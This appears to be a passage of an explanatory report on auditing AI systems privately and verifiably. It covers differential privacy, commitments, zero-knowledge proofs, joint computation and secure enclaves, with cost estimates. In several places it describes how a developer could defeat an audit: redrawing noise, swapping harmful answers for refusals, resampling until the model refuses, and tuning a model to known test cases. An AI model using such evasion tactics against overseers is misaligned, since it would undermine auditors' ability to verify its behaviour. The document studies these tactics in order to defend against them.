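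Companies can add less noise across many releases by using variants of differential privacy that track the combined privacy loss more tightly. The noise then grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, so 52 weekly totals would need about seven times the noise of one, instead of 52 times. These variants weaken the guarantee slightly. Near and Darais warn most strongly about approximate differential privacy, which adds a second number, delta, for the probability that protection fails completely. If delta is more than 1 divided by the number of people in the data, a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes all their data can meet the definition.

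A limited privacy budget also affects how the developer behaves. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that knows how an auditor has divided its privacy budget and follow-up investigations among several kinds of harm. The developer puts its safety work where the auditor will see most clearly. In the worked example, three harms are equally large, but the auditor considers one three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor divides everything equally, the developer reduces each harm to 84% of its original level. If the auditor gives the important harm 80% of the privacy budget and 60% of the follow-up, that harm falls to 69%, but the other two fall only to 95%. By the auditor's own measure, which gives extra weight to harm the auditor can't see well, the uneven split is about 17% better. These figures come from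 a mathematical model, not a real audit, but the incentive seems realistic. An auditor who splits the count into 200 cells should expect the developer to find out which cells get the most attention.

### Randomised response

All of these calculations assume that somebody trustworthy holds the exact data and adds the noise. Randomised response removes that assumption by adding noise to each record before anyone collects it. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) introduced the method for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Out of the interviewer's sight, each person spins a spinner that points to group A with a known probability and otherwise to group B. They then say only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer can't tell from any one answer which group the person belongs to, but can estimate the size of each group from the proportion of yeses.

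This privacy requires a larger sample. In Warner's example, half the population belongs to group A and the spinner points to A 75% of the time. The interviewer then needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers. Warner argued that the method could still be worthwhile, because people who are asked directly may lie.

Randomised response provides differential privacy by keeping each record's true value with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at epsilon 1, and flipping it otherwise. A business customer that did not trust the auditor could apply this to each conversation's label, harmful or harmless, before sending the labels. If the imaginary company's 10 million conversations were all treated this way, about 2.7 million harmless ones would arrive labelled harmful. The auditor can subtract the expected number of false labels, but the estimate has a standard deviation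 of about 3,000, so a true count of 100 could not be detected. Randomised response works much better for common behaviour. If 2 million of the conversations asked for medical advice, an error of 3,000 would hardly matter.

### Small groups in fairness audits

Fairness audits have the same problem when the groups are small. Suppose an employer uses an AI model to screen job applicants, and an auditor wants to know what share of a group of 200 people the model selected. Each applicant can change the number selected by only 1. At epsilon 0.1, the noise added to that number has a standard deviation of about 14, so the reported selection rate is typically off by about 7 percentage points, even if the group's exact size is public.

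If the model selected 100 of 200 women and 120 of 200 men, the true gap would be 10 points. The noise in the gap would also have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the published figures could easily show no gap, or one of 20 points. With 20,000 people in each group, the noise would be only 0.1 points. The auditor could ask for an epsilon of 1, which would reduce the noise in the small groups to 1 point but give each applicant less protection. The noise distorts results most for small minorities, who are often the people a fairness audit is meant to help.

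### Sampling error

Sampling error is a separate problem that arises because the auditor looks at only some of the cases. For example, if the 200 applicants are a random sample from a much larger pool and the model selects half of them, the estimated selection rate for the whole pool has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points before anyone adds noise for privacy.

The earlier figure of 300,000 conversations is the sample size that gives a 95% chance of including at least one harmful conversation when the true rate is 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn conversations include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so *n* has to be about 300,000.

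Differential privacy increases the sample size an auditor needs. If the company adds noise at epsilon 1 to the number of harmful conversations in the sample, the auditor can no longer tell zero from one or two. If the auditor still wants 95% confidence, and also wants a completely clean sample to pass 95% of the time, the sample has to include about 700,000 conversations. If nobody learns which conversations are in the sample, the random draw gives users some protection, so the company could add less noise.

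A count of all 10 million conversations has no sampling error for claims about last month, and protecting one conversation adds noise of only 1.4. A full count is therefore much better than a sample for this kind of claim, where the law and the company's contracts allow it. The auditor would still have to check the classifier.

### Dishonest inputs

Differential privacy does not guarantee that the data were complete or true. If the imaginary company deletes 40 harmful conversations before adding the noise, the company still meets the definition. A company that publishes the figure 50 every month without looking at any data also meets it, with an epsilon of zero.

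The noise can help a company cheat. With a cap of 50 conversations per user, one draw of noise has an 18% chance of lowering the count by 50 or more. A company that secretly drew ten times and published the lowest result would have an 87% chance of getting at least one such draw. The auditor could not distinguish this from a single lucky draw, and the company can't reveal the noise to prove its honesty, because anyone could then subtract it. Burnat and Davidson avoid the problem by assuming that a regulator or trusted audit service runs the release or can verify that the company followed the agreed procedure. They acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a developer that controls the release without such a check.

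## What cryptography and secure hardware guarantee

Differential privacy limits what a published figure reveals, but the auditor still has to trust whoever holds the conversations to count them honestly. Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs, secure multi-party computation and secure enclaves each replace part of that trust with something the auditor can check. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, describes the goal as confirming that audit trails are accurate and complete even when privacy techniques are in use. The four tools are much better at confirming that an audit trail is accurate than that it is complete.

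### Commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any file into a short code, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same code, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two different files with the same code. If the imaginary company publishes the hash of its log at the end of the month, it can't later swap in a different log without the auditor noticing.

A commitment also has to hide its contents, and a plain hash may not. If the only possible records were "harmful" and "harmless", anyone could hash both words and see which result matched the commitment. The company therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. To open the commitment later, it shows the auditor the record and the salt.

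With a single hash of the whole log, the auditor would need all 10 million conversations to check any one of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each conversation with its salt, joins the 10 million hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5 million hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 24 rounds in total because 10 million lies between 2^23 and 2^24. The company then publishes the root.

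*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and gives an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies three hashes, one each for the third entry, the first two entries and the last three. The person checking hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash equals the published root, the entry is in the log.

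For a log of 10 million conversations, the proof needs at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes in total. The auditor reads one conversation and learns nothing about the others. An older design, which links all the entries in one chain, needs far more data. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that it might take 800 MB to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, whereas their tree took 3 KB.

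If the company later changes a word in one conversation, that conversation's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates. An auditor who kept the original root will reject any proof from the altered tree.

The company can also publish a new root every day and prove that it has only added entries. In the seven-entry example, the root of the first four entries becomes one of the two hashes directly below the new root. The company supplies the other, and anyone can combine the two to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. Frequent publication matters because the company can rewrite any entry that no published root covers yet.

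These checks can't detect a conversation that the company never recorded, because it has no hash in the tree. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an event immediately checks that it was included and passes the new root to auditors. An AI company could similarly give users a receipt for each conversation, but a user who got help with a cyberattack is unlikely to report that the log omits it. The auditor could also hold some harmful-looking conversations through ordinary accounts and check that the log includes them, as long as the company can't recognise them as tests.

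The company could also show different roots to different people. Laurie and colleagues' protocol doesn't prevent this, so they say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing each root or having auditors compare the roots they have received.

Commitments must be compatible with users' right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, considers even a salted hash of personal data to be personal data. But its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) are more favourable to perfectly hiding commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. Once the company deletes the original data and the random number needed to open the commitment, nobody can recover or recognise the data. The company could therefore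 erase a conversation and leave its commitment in the tree without invalidating the root. The auditor would still see how many conversations the company could no longer open.

A similar arrangement might help with the 3 million conversations under zero data retention. The company could keep only a 32-byte commitment to each one, 96 MB in total, and give the customer the number needed to open it. If a hospital showed the auditor a conversation from its own records, the auditor could confirm that it was the one the company had handled. The hospital's contract would have to allow the company to keep the commitments.

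### Zero-knowledge proofs

With commitments alone, the auditor can check only the conversations they read. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company (the prover) can convince the auditor (the verifier) of a fact about conversations that stay hidden. The definition comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, and in today's terms it has three parts:

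- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, whatever it tries, except with a tiny probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier sees nothing that they couldn't have generated alone, knowing only that the statement is true. This has to hold even if the verifier breaks the rules to learn more.

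For example, dividing the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 by 7 leaves remainders of 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 count as squares for 7, while 3, 5 and 6 do not. If you replace 7 with the product of two huge secret primes, nobody knows a fast way to tell squares from non-squares without the primes.

Suppose the company knows the primes and wants to convince the auditor that a number *y* is not a square. The auditor secretly flips a coin. On heads they send the company a random square, and on tails a random square multiplied by *y*. If *y* is not a square, neither is the product, so the company can tell which it received. If the company is lying, both messages are random squares and it can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

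An auditor who follows the rules learns nothing else, because they already know how each coin landed. But a dishonest auditor could send the number 42 and learn from the company's reply whether 42 is a square, which they might not have been able to work out themselves. This version may therefore fail the third condition. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that meets it.

Many modern systems replace the auditor's random choices with a hash of the company's own messages, so the company can publish a single proof that anyone can check later. But a company that wants to cheat can retry in private until the hash comes out in its favour, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proving AI responses, allows for 2^64 attempts and still keeps the total chance of a large cheat succeeding below about one in a trillion.

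### Turning a model into equations

To prove something about a model, the company first has to express the model's arithmetic as a set of constraints, which cryptographers call a circuit. Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies two inputs by two secret weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its constraints are:

- *a* = *w*₁ × *x*₁
- *b* = *w*₂ × *x*₂
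- *s* = *a* + *b*
- *y* × (*y* − *s*) = 0, with *y* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ *s*

The last line forces the output *y* to be the larger of zero and *s*. If the inputs are 4 and 1 and the weights are 2 and −3, then *a* is 8, *b* is −3, and both *s* and *y* are 5. If the company claimed an output of 6, the last line would give 6 × 1 = 6 instead of 0.

The auditor knows the constraints, the inputs, the output and a commitment to the weights. The proof shows that the company has weights that match the commitment, along with intermediate values that satisfy every constraint.

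A large model needs billions of constraints, but the auditor doesn't have to check each one. Many proof systems combine them into polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1) so that a single broken constraint makes two polynomials differ when they should be identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the auditor compares them at a point drawn at random from 10^18 possibilities, the chance of missing the difference is at most one in a trillion.

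These constraints work on whole numbers, while models normally use decimals and round them at each step. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), for example, describes a system that converts all of a model's weights to whole numbers. Song objects that the converted copy is not the model customers use and that the two can give different answers, especially over long texts. An honest company might then be unable to prove that an answer came from its model. Song's alternative checks random parts of the original calculation and allows for rounding.

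### What a proof about one answer establishes

If an answer comes with a proof that the committed model produced it from the user's prompt, the user can rule out that the company invented the answer or quietly took it from a smaller model. But the proof doesn't show that the answer is true or harmless. It also doesn't show that the committed model is the one the auditor tested before release, unless the auditor recorded that model's commitment at the time. Song adds that such a proof shows only that the company has a valid record of the calculation, not which chip ran it. The company could have produced the record afterwards.

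The imaginary company needs to prove that the log with the published root contains 10 million conversations and that a committed classifier labels 83 of them harmful. A zero-knowledge proof could establish this without revealing any of the conversations, but it would be just as valid if the classifier missed half of the harmful ones.

Proofs on this scale are not yet practical. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system took 148 seconds to prove 64 tokens (word fragments) of output that the same machine had generated in a tenth of a second. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that such overheads prevent these proofs from being used with frontier models.

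Most of these proofs also assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any particular proof system is affected. If the mathematics behind a proof system fails, a company could forge new proofs. It might also be able to open an old commitment to a different log if the mathematics behind that commitment fails.

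### Secure multi-party computation

Sometimes no single party has all the data. Suppose a hospital, a bank and an insurer use the company's model under zero data retention and keep their own records. Each counts its harmful conversations, and the auditor wants the total. The hospital has 3, the bank 12 and the insurer 5, but none of them wants to reveal its count.

The three customers agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum. Each customer splits its count into three shares, choosing two at random and setting the third so that all three add up to the count. The hospital, for example, splits its 3 into 412, 805 and 786, which add up to 2,003, or 3 when only the last three digits are kept. It keeps the first share and sends one of the remaining two to each of the other customers.

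| | Hospital holds | Bank holds | Insurer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the hospital's count (3) | 412 | 805 | 786 |
| Shares of the bank's count (12) | 150 | 333 | 529 |
| Shares of the insurer's count (5) | 671 | 94 | 240 |
| Sum, last three digits | 233 | 232 | 555 |

Each customer adds up the shares it holds and sends the auditor only the sum. The auditor adds 233, 232 and 555 to get 1,020, drops the thousands and reads off the total of 20.

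With 1,000 customers, it would be easier for each one to send its shares to three computers, run by the AI company, the auditor and a university. Any two computers would hold only two of the three shares of each count, which give no information about it because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 999. All three together could reconstruct every count. Copying shares leaves no trace, so the customers have to trust that at least one of the three organisations would refuse to collude.

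*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes protocols that stay secure as long as one party is honest from those that need an honest majority, which are often much faster. If three organisations each run one computer in a protocol that needs an honest majority, two of them could break it by colluding. Protocols also differ in whether they withstand parties that actively break the rules or only parties that follow them while trying to learn more than they should.

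In the most efficient protocols, the computers can add shares without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. This makes it slow to run a large model, which performs billions of multiplications.

The protocol also accepts whatever the parties enter. If the bank enters 2 instead of 12, the auditor gets a total of 10. Lycklama and colleagues address part of this problem with receipts. When the model gives an answer, the receipt records commitments to the data and the model, so a later audit can check that everyone has supplied the same inputs. Their design also identifies any party that sabotages the computation, since otherwise a company could stop an embarrassing audit without consequences.

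Two related methods are useful for narrower tasks. Private set intersection lets two parties find the records that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. For example, an employer that knows which applicants a model rejected could match them with an agency's data on ethnicity and learn only the rejection rate for each group. xD's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, a US government demonstration, calculates results for groups in a similar way, using a protocol called Private Join and Compute. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, so that only the holder of the key can read the result, but it is very slow for large models.

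### Secure enclaves

Inside a secure enclave, the counting program can work on ordinary, readable conversations. An audit could work as follows:

1. Measurement: the processor loads the program into the enclave and hashes it. This hash is the program's measurement.

2. Remote attestation: the auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. A certificate from the chip maker shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The auditor checks that the measurement matches the program they approved. The random number stops the company from reusing an old attestation.

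3. Key release: the log is on disk in encrypted form. Whoever holds the key, perhaps the hospital, checks the attestation too and then sends the key over a connection that only the program inside the enclave can decrypt.

4. Computation: the program decrypts the conversations inside the enclave and counts the harmful ones. The company's administrators can see only encrypted memory.

5. Restricted output: the program releases the total and nothing else. It signs the total with a key that the attestation covered, so the auditor knows where the figure came from.

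An enclave is usually far faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip runs the program directly instead of proving each step. If the model runs inside the enclave, the attestation can also cover a hash of its weights, so the auditor can identify which model gave the answers.

Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip maker, because an attestation is a signature by a key that the maker has certified. Anyone who stole such a key, or a government that forced the maker to misuse one, could sign a false measurement that looked valid. Song notes that users also have to trust the chip's built-in software and its resistance to indirect leaks, and that the method works only on certain chips. Crosby and Wallach point out that trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker with full physical access. In an audit, that attacker could be the AI company itself, if it owns the machines.

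The auditor also has to trust the program's developers, because attestation identifies the program without showing that it works as it should. If a mistake in the code copies conversations into an error report, the chip will still produce a valid attestation. Someone independent therefore has to read the source code and compile it to confirm that it produces the measured program. Every update changes the measurement, so a company that adjusts its classifier weekly needs a new approval every week.

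The table applies the five questions to each tool when an auditor uses it alone.

| | Commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the records complete? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Only for traffic that has to pass through the enclave |
| Did they come from the model served? | Not shown | Yes, for answers that users can match to a proof | Only with receipts from the time of use | Yes, if the model runs inside |
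| Did the computation run as stated? | Not shown | Yes | Yes, if the protocol withstands active cheating | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| What does the result reveal? | Nothing until the company opens an entry | The proven statement | The result | Whatever the program outputs |
| Whom must the auditor trust? | Whoever ensures that everyone sees the same root | Whoever wrote the constraints | Enough parties not to collude | The chip maker and the program's authors |

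### When a correct answer reveals too much

These tools hide the inputs to a computation, but publishing the answer can still reveal them. In the example with three customers, the bank and the insurer can subtract their own counts from the total of 20 and learn that the hospital had 3 harmful conversations. No improvement to the protocol would stop them, because they don't need anyone's shares. Lycklama and colleagues explicitly say that their guarantee doesn't cover what people can infer from an audit's output, and they advise special care in choosing what an audit computes.

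Designers therefore combine these tools with differential privacy. An enclave can add noise to a count before releasing it, and the parties to a joint computation can generate noise that none of them knows.

A zero-knowledge proof can also stop the company from drawing noise repeatedly and publishing the most flattering result. The company commits to a secret random number, and the auditor then sends another. An agreed formula turns the two numbers into the noise. The company publishes the noisy count with a proof that it followed the formula and used the committed log. The company can't choose the noise, because it committed to its number before seeing the auditor's. The auditor can't subtract the noise without knowing the company's number. The company could still refuse to publish after an unlucky draw, but the auditor would notice.

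If the auditor can ask further questions, the system also has to track how much of the privacy budget each one uses. An enclave can do this, but its operator might restart it from an old saved state that doesn't include the latest questions. The total therefore has to be stored where the operator can't reset it.

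## Experiments with zero-knowledge proofs and joint computation on models

Researchers have built and timed many of these tools, but mostly on models far smaller than those behind chatbots. Many of the experiments use models that approve loans or predict people's incomes, some with little more than a hundred weights. Researchers often try to prove that such a model is fair, because a short formula can define fairness.

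### Proving that a small model is fair

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus et al., 2018) used secure multi-party computation to train a fair model without revealing anyone's protected attributes, the characteristics such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes how the method works. Loan applicants, for example, send details such as income to the lender, but split their protected attributes into shares for the lender and a regulator. The lender and regulator then jointly train a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds up the results. The regulator can later check whether the lender's decisions match those of that model.

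The lender still sees everything except the protected attributes, and could recover those too if the regulator colluded. The method also requires the regulator to take part in training. That may be acceptable for a logistic regression, but training a frontier model this way would be far too slow.

*FairProof*, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2024, leaves training to the company and uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep the weights hidden. It deals with individual fairness, meaning that similar people get similar treatment whatever group they belong to. Franzese and colleagues report its speed on a network of only 130 weights that predicted income from a standard dataset of about 45,000 people. Each answer and its proof took about four minutes to arrive, and the company needed another 80 seconds of background computing per answer.

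OATH, the system that Franzese and colleagues built, avoids the wait by postponing the proofs. It deals with group fairness, which can be measured by the gap between two groups' approval rates. The system works in three stages:

1. The company commits to its model and proves that the gap is below an agreed limit on a dataset that the company chose.

2. Each applicant sends the company a signed request and gets a signed answer. The applicant's software then sends the auditor a hash of the request, the answer and any random numbers the model used.

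3. At the audit, the company commits to all the requests and answers and proves that the gap across them is below the limit. The auditor draws a random sample from each group. For each sampled answer, the company proves that it came from the committed model and matches the applicant's hash.

The auditor learns the model's maximum possible size and how many requests came from each group, but never sees the weights or anyone's request. If a check fails, the signatures show whether the company or the applicant lied.

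The sample catches cheating because a company can't change the gap much without falsifying many answers. To shift it by an amount *d*, the company has to falsify at least *d*/2 of the answers in one of the groups. If the auditor checks *n* answers from each group, the company escapes with a probability of at most

(1 − *d*/2)^*n*

Franzese and colleagues check 3,800 answers from each group. A company that shifted the gap by 1 percentage point would then have about a 1 in 200 million chance of escaping detection, and one that shifted it by a quarter of a point would have a chance of just under 1%. These chances don't depend on how many answers the company gave in total, so the audit takes less work per answer as the service grows.

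The second stage takes about a quarter of a second. With a logistic regression, the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. With the 130-weight network, the background computing averaged about 6 milliseconds per answer over a million answers. This is thousands of times less than FairProof needed, though the two systems prove different kinds of fairness. Franzese and colleagues used the speed of an existing proof system to estimate the computing time for an image-recognition network with 42.5 million weights, without running the audit. They estimate that a million answers would take about 115 days in total, compared with 17 years if the company proved every answer.

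OATH also helps show that the company's records are complete, which commitments alone can't do. The auditor gets the hashes from the applicants, so the company can't drop rejected women from its records without the auditor noticing. But this only works if the applicants are real and their software sends the hashes. A cyberattacker's software might not send them.

*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) aims to certify a model before release, without involving real users. According to the paper, earlier designs either require continuous auditing during use or overlook ways for a dishonest company to pass. For example, a company that sees the test cases before committing to a model can train it to behave well on those cases and badly on others. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found six of nine earlier schemes at least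 partly vulnerable to this or a similar trick.

AudiFair combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, in which two parties who distrust each other produce random numbers that neither can control. It needs coin tossing because it generates its test data, which either party might want to rig. Luck and colleagues, three of whom also worked on AudiFair, explain the order that such an audit should follow. The company first commits to its model, so that it cannot change the model after seeing the test cases. The auditor then draws fresh cases, and the company proves how the model performs on them.

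One test of AudiFair used a model made of 100 small decision trees and 10,000 generated cases with 10 facts about each. The company's side took 42 seconds to generate the proof and the auditor's side took 2 seconds to check it, and the model stayed hidden. The result applies only to the generated cases, so a lender whose real applicants are very different from them could pass AudiFair and still have a large gap in practice. OATH would detect that gap, but only after the lender had turned people down.

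Luck and colleagues also calculate how many fresh cases an auditor needs. Suppose a model may make errors in at most a share *t* of cases, and the auditor passes it if the measured share is no more than *t* + *m*, where *m* is a safety margin. With *n* cases, the chance of failing a model that meets the limit is at most

2 × e^(−2*nm*²)

The same bound applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2*m*. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, both chances are below 1 in 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A margin of one or two percentage points is probably acceptable for auditing a loan model, but it would be useless for checking whether a rate is below 1 in 100,000.

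### Proving test scores, training data and single answers

Companies can use similar proofs for claims other than fairness. South presents "verifiable evaluations", in which a company publishes a model's test results with a proof that the model achieved them, without releasing its weights. The proofs are zkSNARKs, an especially short type of zero-knowledge proof. An AI company could use one to prove how its model scored on a safety test, but customers would still have to decide whether the test was any good.

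ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, covers training as well. The company proves that it trained the hidden model on a hidden dataset, and can then prove that its answers to an auditor's questions about either are correct. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lists checks for copyrighted material and for censorship among ZkAudit's uses, and reports that it supports a recommendation model and MobileNet v2, a compact image-recognition model. An auditor could use such a system to check whether a company had trained on a certain book, but it would reveal little about what users do with the model.

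Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for running such audits with existing proof software. In their example, a bank has to show that its approved model produced a certain credit-risk score. The auditor receives the proof, a key for checking it, a commitment to the model and the root of a Merkle tree of approved inputs. The weights and the customer's data stay hidden. The table shows how long they took to prove a single answer from models that work on tabular personal data. They tested the logistic regression with two proof programs, ezkl and snarkjs.

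| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression for income, with ezkl | 110 | 0.61 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 33 KB |
| Logistic regression for income, with snarkjs | 110 | 0.41 seconds | 0.33 seconds | 21 KB |
| Small neural network for credit risk, with ezkl | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 21 KB |

These times are short enough for a bank that has to justify a disputed decision. But the logistic regression itself takes only about 5 millionths of a second, so proving its answer with ezkl takes more than 100,000 times as long as computing it.

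Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested five versions of MobileNet v2 with between 0.4 million and 3.5 million weights. Each took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds to prove, although the largest needs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. The researchers attribute the similar times to ezkl padding each calculation to a standard size, which was the same for all five versions. If so, the smallest version must have left nearly all of that space empty. They also ran each version only once, so someone should repeat the test before planning an audit around these figures.

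The whole framework has two limitations. Converting the model's decimals to whole numbers can introduce relative errors of up to 0.1%, enough to change a borderline decision. Someone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could also break the mathematics behind both proof programs and forge proofs. Proofs that rely only on hash functions should withstand such a computer, but they are longer and take more time to check. An auditor who needs the evidence to hold up for decades might accept these drawbacks.

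### Proving a month of a chatbot's answers

Joint computation is slow even for ordinary neural networks. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, two computers jointly running a mid-sized network took 30 seconds to classify one image and exchanged gigabytes of data. A chatbot's model is much larger, and it has to run again for every token of its answer. Scaramuzza and colleagues also cite Priveri, a system in which several organisations jointly run a language model and slip in test inputs to detect cheating. Priveri took 22 seconds to produce one token from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about three hours.

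With a zero-knowledge proof, the user can have the answer immediately and the company can prove it later. In 2024, *zkLLM* showed that this was possible for a language model with 13 billion weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead for a model of that size at up to 15 minutes for a single token. *zkComposer* reports a newer result of 148 seconds for 64 tokens, or about 2.3 seconds per token.

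Suppose each of the imaginary company's 10 million monthly conversations contains 500 tokens of answers. The company wants to finish proving each month's conversations within 30 days, running computers like those in the experiments day and night.

| What the company proves | Time per conversation | Computers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The label from a classifier with 7,800 weights | 0.74 seconds | 3 |
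| The label from a classifier with 3.5 million weights | 7.8 seconds | 30 |
| The answers, at 2.3 seconds per token | 19 minutes | 4,500 |
| The answers, at 15 minutes per token | 5 days | 1.7 million |

If each computer costs $2 an hour, proving the answers at the faster speed would cost about $6.4 million a month, or 64 cents per conversation. Generating the same answers would cost about $4,300 in total. The proving estimate is probably too low for a frontier model, because a computer that can generate 64 tokens in a tenth of a second is presumably running a small one. A prover ten times faster would need 450 computers for the same small model.

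The figure of 1.7 million computers may be too high. Once an answer exists, a company can in principle check all of its tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. If a single 15-minute proof could cover a whole conversation, about 3,500 computers would be enough.

The proofs in the first two rows need much less computation because they would show only that the company applied its classifier correctly to every conversation in the log, not that the answers in the log came from the model. Those experiments also used credit-risk and image models as stand-ins for the classifier. A classifier that could reliably recognise serious help with a cyberattack would probably have to be a language model. It would only have to produce a single label, though, so proving its work could still take much less computation than proving 500 tokens of answers.

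*Beyond Training* judged zero-knowledge proofs too costly for frontier models. It also compared 20 methods for overseeing models in use with evidence from four vendors, and found that 15 had a commercial technical basis.

### Checking a random share

A company can cut the cost by proving only some of its answers, as long as it can't predict which ones the auditor will choose. It first commits to the whole log, and the auditor then picks conversations at random. If the auditor checks a share *s* of the log and *k* of its answers are false, the chance of catching at least one is

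1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

A false answer here is one the committed model did not give. The table shows the auditor's chance of catching the imaginary company. The number of computers is based on an assumed 2.3 seconds per token and a 30-day deadline.

| Share checked | Conversations checked | Computers needed | 50 false answers | 1,000 false answers | 100,000 false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 300 | 1, for 4 days | 0.1% | 3% | 95% |
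| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5 | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 45 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 million | 450 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks work well against a company that secretly uses a cheaper model to save money, because it has to do this often to save much. If it does so in 1% of conversations, 300 proofs give the auditor a 95% chance of noticing. One computer could produce the proofs in four days.

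Spot checks work much less well for the company's claim about cyberattacks. Suppose the model gave serious help in 150 conversations and the company replaced 51 of the harmful answers with polite refusals to get below its limit of 100. The auditor would have to check about 6% of all conversations, or 600,000, to have a 95% chance of catching this. That would take about 270 computers and cost nearly $400,000 a month, which is a small fraction of the cost of proving everything but about 90 times the cost of generating all the answers.

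The auditor could accept slower detection. If it checked 1% of conversations, it would have a 95% chance of catching a company that replaced about 50 answers every month within six months. This may be enough to deter a company that expects to stay in business, particularly if the penalty for one false answer is severe.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a company could give the model the same harmful request repeatedly until it refused, then put that refusal in the log. The proof would be valid because the committed model did produce the refusal. OATH's hashes would prevent this because they cover the answer that the user received. Without such hashes, the company would have to commit to each answer as it sent it, and the auditor would need a way to confirm that it had.

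An auditor can also check only part of the work behind each answer. Jin and colleagues built a system in which the company saves the model's intermediate results at several points in the calculation and gives the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks two of these points, and a secure enclave recalculates the stretch between them and checks that the results match, apart from small rounding differences. The weights stay hidden from the customer.

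This saves work for each answer but lowers the chance of catching a false one. If there are ten stretches and the company falsified only one, checking one stretch has a 10% chance of finding it. An auditor who checked one stretch in each of 600,000 conversations would then have only about a 26% chance of catching a company that had given 51 false answers. A company that had used a cheaper model throughout would find it harder to hide, because to make nine of the ten stretches look right it would have to run most of the expensive model anyway and lose most of the savings.

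All of these checks require the conversation to still exist when the auditor selects it, which is a problem for the 3 million conversations under zero data retention. The customer could keep a copy and return it to the company when the auditor asks for a proof. Alternatively, the auditor's computer could select, say, one in a hundred conversations as their commitments arrive. The company would keep each selected conversation for the 19 minutes or so that its proof takes, and delete the rest as promised. Its contracts would have to allow that delay.

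## Experiments with audits inside secure hardware

Secure enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, so researchers have run far larger models in them, with up to about 744 billion weights. Most of these experiments tested a model on an evaluator's own questions, so they protected the questions and the weights rather than users' conversations.

### Tests on an evaluator's questions

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a prototype in which the AI company sends an encrypted model to an enclave and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and a scoring program. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation that covers hashes of the model, the questions and the program. If the company later serves users from an enclave, each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the published score, so users can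 check that the auditor tested the same model.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in a type of Amazon enclave that works only with ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave, so the enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models, produced 202 tokens per second.

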